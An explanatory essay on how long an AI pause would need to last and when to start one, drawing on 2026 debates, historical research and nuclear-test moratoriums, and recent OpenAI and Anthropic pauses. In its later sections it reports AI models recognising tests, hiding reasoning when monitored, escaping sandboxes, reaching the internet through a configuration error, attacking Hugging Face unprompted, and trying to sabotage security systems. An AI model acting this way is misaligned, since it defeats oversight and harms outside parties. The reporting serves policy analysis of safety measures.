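# How long an AI pause must last to be useful, and when to use one if political will is limited

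## What is an AI pause, and why are its length and timing disputed together?

An AI pause is a temporary stop to training or developing artificial intelligence systems above some level of capability. Its advocates want more time for safety research (work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on detecting when they do not) and for governments to write rules and build the means to enforce them. Proposals usually target frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and most do not restrict smaller models or new uses of existing ones. A slowdown is milder, with development continuing at a deliberately reduced pace. The two overlap in practice, since a company that stops one activity for a few weeks but continues the rest has partly paused and partly slowed down.

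### Four choices that define a pause

The word "pause" is too vague to identify a specific proposal or decision. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.) StanislavKrym (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, called this a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’* (2026), led with a delayed release. Amodei's essay announcing the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". All three descriptions are defensible, so understanding what someone is proposing, or what a company has done, requires knowing what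 stops, who stops, for how long, and what ends it.

AI pauses differ in what they stop. A company can withhold a finished model from the public while its own staff go on using it, hold off training the next model, or halt all research that raises capabilities, down to small experiments with better algorithms. These differ so much in effect that the advertised length of a pause can mislead badly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran Anthropic's delay through the group's model of AI progress. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a six-week hold on pretraining, with other research and development continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the model slightly understates the delay. In the same model, a rule that looks shorter has a bigger effect: if a company waited 14 days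 before using each new frontier model for AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. These are medians of wide distributions, from a group that favours much stronger measures, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But it seems safe to conclude that pausing only pretraining for six weeks delays progress by much less than six weeks.

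*We're Not Ready* (2023), by Holden Karnofsky, describes one of the broadest pauses. He wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on all investment in and work on general improvements to AI capabilities beyond the current state of the art. The pause would also cover building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. He did not expect this to happen, and was less sure whether a partial pause would be good.

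Pauses differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while others continue. Anthropic's delay, for example, binds only Anthropic. In an international pause, the main AI powers agree to stop and check on one another. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations for an international slowdown to follow. The more parties a pause binds, the more policing it needs, and much of the opposition is to that policing. At a conference panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

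Serious proposals for the length of a pause range from weeks to decades because their supporters expect different things to happen during it. Six weeks may be enough to tighten the security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Nobody claims that six weeks is enough to work out how to control a system much smarter than its makers. Lifland thinks that task requires many years of slowdown.

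A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as a regulator being up and running or developers showing with high confidence that the next system is safe. A date is simplest and everyone can verify it, but it arrives whether or not the work is done. A condition fits the purpose better, but it may take far longer to meet than anyone planned, and people can dispute whether the developers have met it. Anthropic combined the two, with a minimum of six weeks and the option to extend if the company is unsatisfied with its progress on safety and security. Some proposals also attach a condition to the start. Under a conditional pause, a developer promises in advance to stop if a stated trigger occurs, for example if testers find that a model has a particular dangerous capability.

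### The six-month letter and what replaced it

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Some 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI laboratories for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, but the laboratories did not pause.

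That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter. But Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to signal support for something else. The participants' main objection was that a six-month pause might stop nothing, because most people thought the companies would spend longer than that preparing for their next big training run anyway.

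Alexander sorted the positions he found into types, four of which involve stopping. In a simple pause, companies stop for a fixed period such as six months and then resume. In a surgical pause, developers save the stop for the moment just before dangerous AI arrives, and hold it for about as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. In a regulatory pause, development stops until governments have set up an agency able to examine frontier models, and then continues under that agency's eye. In a total stop, governments ban frontier development outright and keep the ban going for as long as they can, which might be a few decades. (His remaining type was no pause at all, on the view that stopping would do more harm than good.)

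Supporters of a total stop or a regulatory pause have little reason to delay the start, because they expect the pause to last until it has achieved its purpose. Surgical pausers, however, worry about the start date because they assume the pause will be short.

Since then, models have advanced well beyond GPT-4. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that they now help design quantum circuits and find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. In *AI #195* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some of their training during 2026, but no government has yet ordered a pause. Large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections have made American safety legislation more likely, according to The Business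 Times.

### One pause or several?

The clearest statement of the problem comes from a 2026 exchange of comments between Wei Dai and Tom Davidson on the Effective Altruism Forum. Dai is a computer scientist who has warned for years that AI may turn out worse at philosophy than at science. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The philosopher William MacAskill is pessimistic about how good the future will be even if humanity survives, yet he would rather see a pause once AI has reached human level than now. Dai found this odd because many chances to improve the future come during the development of AI, some of them early. More of these chances pass with each month without a pause, while few people are working on them. A pause now would give people time to study how AI systems could become competent at moral reasoning, and to persuade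 companies to care about this at all.

Davidson replied that a pause would do far more good for problems like these, "plausibly by 10x", once AI was capable enough to help significantly with solving them. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. But he called his view very tentative, accepted that quibbling over the date might make any pause less likely, and said that a world on the verge of an international pause would be better than the actual one.

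"Why assume that there can only be one pause?" Dai replied. He argued that pausing now could make a later pause both more likely and more useful. Governments would have built the machinery and set a precedent, and the AI systems that came out of the first pause might be better aligned with human intentions and more helpful in the areas that matter. He conceded that if there is only the will for a single short pause, it becomes unclear when best to use it.

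That was close to Davidson's earlier view. He normally thought of the world as having "limited chips to spend on pausing", so the problem is when to use them. He thought this view made sense for people who worry that irresponsible developers will catch up during a pause, or who give weight to the wish of people alive today to survive, since a long delay to AI's benefits might prevent that. He conceded that a pause today might make a future one more likely, but thought it might also make one less likely if people saw nothing concrete come of it. He thought a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved roughly nothing useful.

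Neither of them disputes that short pauses exist or that later AI could help with research. They disagree about whether the amount of pausing available is limited. This matters because the length of pause needed depends on when it starts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a month of pause yields one unit of useful safety work today and ten units in two years, which applies Davidson's guess to safety research in general. Suppose also that the job needs 60 units, and that the rate of work stays constant during a pause because the AI systems don't change. A pause that starts today must then last five years, while one that starts in two years must last six months.

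How much the start date matters depends on how long the world is willing to pause. If it will stop for as long as the work takes, a pause starting either today or in two years would get the work done. Starting today means several years of waiting, while starting later means two more years of development without a solution, during which something may go badly wrong or the chance to stop may disappear. The choice matters but isn't desperate, and a cautious person could reasonably start today. If the world will stop only once, for six months, the result depends almost entirely on the date. A pause today would complete only 6 of the 60 units of work, whereas a pause in two years would complete all 60, unless dangerous AI had already arrived, in which case it would achieve nothing.

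A renewable pause is easier to time. Two six-month pauses, one now and one in two years, yield 6 and 60 units respectively, but the early pause may also affect whether the later one happens. If Δ is the change it makes to the probability of the later pause, the expected gain from pausing early is 6 + 60Δ units, which is negative if the early pause lowers that probability by more than ten percentage points. Dai expects Δ to be positive because of the machinery and precedent an early pause would create. Davidson thinks Δ could be positive or negative, and fears that an unproductive pause would make it negative. Because the later pause is worth ten times as much, even a modest effect on political will (the readiness of governments, companies and the public to bear the burdens of a pause) can outweigh all the research done in the early one.

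The sum also shows why someone might not care about the date. One commenter in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of Dai's brief posts, thought it "wildly unlikely" that a pause of any achievable length would solve the problems at stake. The work might need 6,000 units rather than 60, in which case a six-month pause would complete very little of it in either year. Dai and Davidson argued about when and how often to pause, but neither estimated how much work is needed.

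## How much time would useful safety research need?

Safety research includes tasks of very different lengths, so Dai and Davidson had no single figure to use for the time it needs. Running a standard set of tests on a finished model takes days or weeks, while nobody has a credible schedule for working out how to control a system smarter than its makers. A pause long enough for one of these tasks can be useless for the other, so it helps to sort the work by duration before asking how long a pause should be.

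### From weeks to decades

Weeks are enough to test existing models and repair known faults. OpenAI paused for both purposes in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company stopped some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026), OpenAI held back its largest training run for a few weeks while staff improved security and ran extra safety tests.

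OpenAI's new model, Astra, could tell around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was only weak evidence that it was safe. When told that someone was reading its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces as it works), it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A few weeks had been enough to run the tests, but developing tests that a model can't recognise is a research project and would take longer.

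Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) credits the company's six-week delay with helping. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports the fixes without connecting them to the delay. The delay had been running for a month at most when Amodei gave the figure, so some of the fixes may well predate it. The count also doesn't show how many of the issues mattered, and a single remaining issue could be enough for a thief.

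New working arrangements take months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether the company follows its own safety practices. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and that METR published findings in November. Getting from the promise to published findings therefore took about two months, at a company that wanted the arrangement. Even so, Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

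Rebuilding a company's systems probably takes longer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal, and is gradually replacing outside software with its own. The company seems unlikely to finish replacing that software by January.

Protecting model weights from a foreign government would take years, though the evidence for this is thin. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that the information security needed for advanced AI "could take years to build up", but he didn't break down the work. Three years later Anthropic was still finding thousands of faults, which fits his guess but doesn't prove it. Security competed with new products for staff during those years, so a company that put security first might go faster.

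Passing laws and setting up regulators can also take years. Amodei advocated regulation in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, and in November 2026 he was still offering Congress "an early outline" of possible frontier AI legislation. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he wrote that passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly, so companies should agree on standards among themselves in the meantime. Once a law passed, a new agency would have to hire people who understand the models, in competition with the companies that build them.

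Nobody can predict when a basic advance in alignment will come. In June 2023, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, charted his uncertainty about how hard alignment is, on a scale from trivial to impossible. His probabilities had a bump between the steam engine and the Apollo missions, and he judged that existing safety work had got about as far as the steam engine. He added that a world where alignment is impossible may look very much like one where it is easy. If so, researchers could make steady progress for years without learning how much remained. It is even harder to predict when anyone will resolve the philosophical questions that worry Dai, such as how an AI system could become competent at moral reasoning, because people don't agree on what would count as an answer.

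### "An extra year or two", or decades

Karnofsky suggested the longest timeframe, writing in 2023 that even decades, with a lot of effort, "might or might not be enough time to prepare". He thought sufficient protection needed both better security and breakthroughs in alignment, and that the field was too young for anyone to predict when the breakthroughs would come. He also saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and thought adequate protection was unrealistic in that case.

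The length of his ideal pause followed from the condition for ending it. Development would resume when it was clear how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before the risk rose above that. He found it plausible that the world should spend decades or more either paused or moving in small steps between pauses. (Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A long halt would hardly have served that interest.)

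Amodei asked for much less in September 2026. He believed that if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express, he wanted the time for more careful day-to-day operations, alignment with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and longer testing. He saw the need as urgent because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that July without being told to, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

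Karnofsky and Amodei differ on how much time is needed partly because Karnofsky wanted the risk to be negligible before anyone went further, while Amodei wanted it greatly reduced. Their time requirements don't strictly conflict, since a year or two of better testing and tighter operations could plausibly reduce the risk a lot without coming near Karnofsky's standard.

By November, however, Amodei was claiming that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which is much harder to reconcile with a timeline of a year or two. Lifland replied that the field is more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up the research with AI. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, and asked for a much better safety case. The complaint is fair, but Lifland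 doesn't base his "many years" on a list of research tasks with time estimates either. These informed judgements about an unsolved problem are good reason to doubt that a few months would be enough, but they are too imprecise to show whether the research would take five years or twenty.

Amodei's figure of a year or two refers to a delay in the arrival of dangerous models. Nobody would have to stop work for that long, and he explicitly did not propose halting training, but the measures would have to be strong enough to produce the delay. In November he recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate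 assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The waiting period is only one of Amodei's proposals, but on these estimates it would provide less than half of even a one-year delay.

In an essay of 30 November 2026, reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models. Requiring a result avoids guessing how long the work will take, but the wait could be very long, since Astra had already shown how a model can defeat the two main ways of monitoring it.

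### Can research advance without better models?

Extra time helps little if researchers can't make progress with it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate, expected them to make very little, based on the field's record. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study. They developed theories, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments.

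Belrose had a low opinion of what this had produced. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, had admitted that its efforts failed. She said Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", which model machines that have to learn what people want, was widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern systems. She thought the theorists might even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. Once researchers had large language models, they learned to turn them into helpful assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become accepted because no experiment could refute it.

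The history doesn't quite support that forecast. Researchers before 2020 had no capable models, but researchers in a pause would keep all the models they had when it began. Karnofsky thought the models of 2023 could already teach people "a huge amount" about alignment. Belrose's winter would set in only if researchers ran out of useful things to learn from those models soon after the pause began, and she offered no evidence that they would.

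Her best example of success, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relied partly on the kind of toy experiments she thought had achieved little. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the technique in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots. Better models made it far more useful, but some of the groundwork predated them.

Critics in the debate also questioned how she measured progress. One replied that training a model to be polite may only teach it to play a nicer character and leave its underlying goals unchanged. The same critic pointed out that the earlier theorists' failure doesn't show that newer methods work. If alignment is as hard as those theorists believed, most attempts would probably fail, including the current ones.

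Even so, Belrose was right that some research isn't possible until models show the behaviour being studied. Amodei likewise wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. Astra, for example, can recognise a test, an ability nobody could have studied closely in a model too weak to have it. Belrose's argument therefore counts much more against a pause in 2023 than against one now, though it will apply again to any dangerous behaviour that only the next generation shows.

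### Setup time

Even with good models to study, researchers can't start most new projects on the first day of a pause. Managers have to reassign staff, the staff need access to models and computers, and someone has to build the experiments. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows why this matters:

productive time = length of pause − setup time, and never below zero

If setup takes two months, a two-month pause leaves no time for research and a six-month pause leaves four months. A project that needs three months of research after setup needs a five-month pause. If the pause lasts three months, only a third of that research will be done when it ends.

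Anthropic's delay shows that setup can take up a large share of a short pause. By the time Amodei announced the delay, dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin reports that more than 100 others, including several of the most senior capabilities leads, were still moving. Suppose, for illustration, that each person needs three weeks to become useful in a new team. Someone who moved on the first day of a six-week delay would contribute three weeks of work before it ended, while someone who moved in the fourth week would contribute nothing.

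The formula understates the value of a pause in one respect, because work can continue after the pause ends. If the transferred staff stay in their new roles after January, what they learn in their first weeks will still be useful later. But they may not finish before the company trains its next model.

Setup time also applies only to the people and projects that a pause brings in. If 100 researchers are already working on safety, and 100 more join when a pause begins but need two months to get started, a two-month pause yields 200 researcher-months of work, all from the original team. A six-month pause yields 600 from the original team and 400 from the newcomers. The original team would have done as much work without a pause, but the pause lets it finish more of that work before the next model arrives.

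A short pause is most useful when the people, tools and targets are already in place. Evaluators with access to a finished model can rerun their tests on it, and engineers with a list of known faults can start fixing them the same day. A security team can withdraw access from staff who don't need it, and researchers can finish experiments that are already running.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and work of this kind could also fit into that wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. A team that could continue the same work through all six waits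 could finish a modest research project, but one that had to start over each time would get little done beyond routine tests.

Companies and governments can do some of the setup before a pause begins. If they did all of it in the two-month example, they would gain two months of research time in any pause at least that long. A two-month pause would then provide two months of research time instead of none, and a six-month pause would provide six months instead of four, a 50% gain. For a two-year pause the gain would be only about 9%, so preparation matters most to people who expect a short pause.

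Some of the preparation can happen before a pause. Anthropic spent the autumn of 2026 arranging access for evaluators, so they would not have to start from scratch if the company halted all frontier development now. It could also build isolated clusters in advance, and legislators could have a bill drafted. Karnofsky made a similar point about politics in *We're Not Ready*. He supported responsible scaling policies, company rules that include conditional pauses, partly because he thought the most valuable step was agreeing to prepare for a pause at all, and people could revise the conditions later.

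Some setup is hard to do before a pause. A company in a race has little reason to move its best engineers to safety work months ahead of a pause that may never come, because its rivals could use those months to overtake it. Setup tasks that take years would have to start years in advance. Researchers can write general-purpose tests before a new model exists, but they can't design an experiment around a behaviour nobody has seen yet.

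## What have real pauses achieved in the time they had?

Scientists, governments and AI companies have all paused risky work, so we have some record of what people get done during a pause. Three of the non-AI pauses below began with a date or a deadline, and all three ran well past it. Most of the AI companies' pauses in 2026 ended within weeks.

| What stopped | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
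| Some recombinant DNA experiments, from July 1974 | Until people understood the hazards or could contain them | 7 months |
| Studies making bird flu more transmissible, from January 2012 | 60 days | 1 year |
| US funding for some virus experiments, from October 2014 | Until a new policy | 3 years 2 months |
| US funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", from May 2025 | Until a new policy, due within 120 days | More than 120 days |
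| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, from November 1958 | 1 year, renewable | 2 years 10 months |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments, from April 2026 | Not announced | About a month |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer 2026 | Not announced | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run, summer 2026 | Until new safeguards were ready | Until 28 August |
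| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, summer 2026 | Not announced | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, from September 2026 | Until the company trusted its safeguards | 11 days |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Unfinished in early December |

Most of these pauses produced rules or repairs, but much less new knowledge about the danger, partly because the best way to learn about it was sometimes to do the paused work.

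### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off an experiment of this kind, led a US National Academy of Sciences committee on the problem. On 26 July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. The signatories urged caution about some other work but did not ask anyone to stop it.

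Berg's group set no end date for the pause. Researchers were to wait until they understood the hazards better or had a way to stop the new organisms from spreading. But the group called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause something close to a deadline.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety. They drafted a statement on the last night, and the participants accepted most of it the next morning. The statement replaced the moratorium with a requirement for stronger containment in riskier experiments, and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. Containment could mean using a sealed laboratory or bacteria too weak to survive outside one.

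The moratorium had lasted seven months, but permanent American rules took much longer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued them on 23 June 1976, and researchers worked under the Asilomar recommendations until then. Some of the delay was technical, because Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama took longer to breed a suitably weak strain than people at Asilomar had expected.

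The scientists had agreed on how to handle the danger before anyone measured it. In 1979 Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH reported that they had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, inside a maximum-containment laboratory, and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. This was one of the experiments that Berg's group had asked people not to do, so a longer moratorium would not have produced the finding. It is at least one good precedent for Belrose's objection to an AI pause, that researchers can't learn about systems they aren't allowed to build. NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by bacteria.

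Asilomar is the usual example of a pause that worked, but it took place under favourable conditions. The moratorium covered a small part of one field. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer true once many had ties to companies. The Asilomar scientists also knew roughly how to contain their experiments, because laboratories for dangerous germs already existed. AI researchers meeting for four days could agree on a list of risky experiments, but they could not specify how to contain a superintelligent system.

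### Influenza: sixty days became a year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to know whether the virus might evolve this ability in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that others would copy the work. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

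The original sixty days allowed time for one meeting, in Geneva in February 2012, where experts gathered by the World Health Organization recommended a longer pause. The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, a year after it began. By then both teams had published their original results in full, and the US government had written a policy on reviewing research that others could misuse. The researchers said that some countries had settled the conditions for resuming but others, including the United States, had not, so they advised anyone working in the US or with US funding to keep waiting. The US government issued its rules for funding the work a month later.

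The pause provided time to work on policy and achieved little else. The people whose work had stopped decided when to resume it, an awkward feature that the AI companies' pauses share.

A second, much longer pause began on 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at US government laboratories. The White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. These experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities and is mostly harmless. The halt affected 21 projects at first, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

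This pause lasted more than three years, and its timetable is instructive:

- NIH took about five months to hire a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits.
- Gryphon took about nine months to produce a draft of more than a thousand pages.
- A government advisory board took another five months to agree on its recommendations, in May 2016.
- The White House took until January 2017 to issue guidance based on them.
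- The Department of Health and Human Services took until 19 December 2017 to adopt a review process, and NIH lifted the pause that day.

Analysis and advice took about 19 months, and turning the advice into a rule took another 19. The government changed partway through, which probably slowed the work. The analysis also did not settle the central question. Gryphon found that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would happen. Nobody had collected the necessary data before the pause, and the consultancy could not make up for that in nine months.

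After the pause, the department's reviewers cleared two flu projects to go ahead, one of Kawaoka's and one involving Fouchier. The public learned of this in February 2019 from a report in *Science*. The result, a review process under which the original research could continue, may have been right, but it took seven years of argument to reach.

Dissatisfaction with the review process led to a new federal policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to write a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until it was ready. NIH suspended dozens of projects that July. The deadline passed in September without a replacement.

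Government pauses of this kind last as long as it takes to write the rules, which for AI matters most to supporters of a regulatory pause. The US government took more than three years to design a review process for about twenty research projects it was funding. It could move faster in an emergency, and AI would get far more attention than flu research did. Still, anyone who expects a new regulator to be working within six months needs to explain why the process would be so much faster this time.

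### Nuclear tests: everyone stopped, then everyone started again

The nuclear test moratorium is a better guide to a pause between hostile powers than the pauses in virology and molecular biology, because researchers in those fields compete but don't usually see each other as enemies.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both went ahead with the tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September, after a six-month pause that had changed little.

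President Eisenhower's offer on 22 August led to the joint pause. He proposed to suspend American tests for a year once treaty talks opened on 31 October, and to renew the suspension each year if the talks and an inspection system made progress. After two final Soviet tests in early November, all three powers stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors in place.

Diplomats used the time to negotiate, while scientists worked on detection. At first the research made agreement harder. In January 1959 American officials presented new data from their final underground tests, suggesting that small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than experts on both sides had believed the previous summer. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The US government responded with Project Vela, a research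 programme on detection, but most of its results came after the moratorium had collapsed. Safety research during an AI pause could easily go the same way, showing that the problem is harder than it looked. That would be useful to learn, but it would give nobody a reason to expect the pause to finish on time.

Weapons work didn't stop either. Scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments that used real weapon materials but released almost no nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union secretly prepared a huge series of tests.

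The moratorium had been weakening since the end of 1959, when Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the largest in history on 30 October. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

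The three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, almost two years after the moratorium collapsed. It banned only tests that each side could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and still allowed underground tests. The years of talks during the moratorium gave the negotiators drafts to work from. Fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis also pushed them towards a deal, so nobody can say how much the moratorium contributed.

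The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 kept the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing for 34 months without inspections. An AI pause without inspectors would probably be harder to sustain, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, while a data centre looks the same from outside whether or not it is training a model.

### OpenAI stops twice

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on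 the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing in mid-August while the largest runs were on hold.

OpenAI used the time mainly to repair its defences. It put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models, cut riskier work off from the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. It also extended its monitoring, which before July had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left some training runs that involved tools unwatched. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes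 to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. It continues after training restarts, so a two-week pause also caused a small, lasting slowdown.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It also reports that Astra behaved better. In one test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could try to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when running without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

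The two-week pause can't have contributed much to that improvement, because OpenAI describes Astra's alignment as the culmination of several long-running projects, some of them dating back to pretraining. A perfect score is also less reassuring because Astra tends to recognise tests. The pause did let OpenAI apply its existing alignment techniques at more stages of training, which is worth doing, but the company did not report discovering any new ones.

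OpenAI spent August tightening its network controls to prevent models from gaining access to the internet, but in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model, an agent in a training run, reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. A Norwegian report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, instead links the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer.

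OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and it set no date. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked. It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It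 said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

This is an impressive amount of work for 11 days. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, so finding it also helped people outside the company. Security testing suits a short pause because it needs little setup and a successful escape is easy to recognise.

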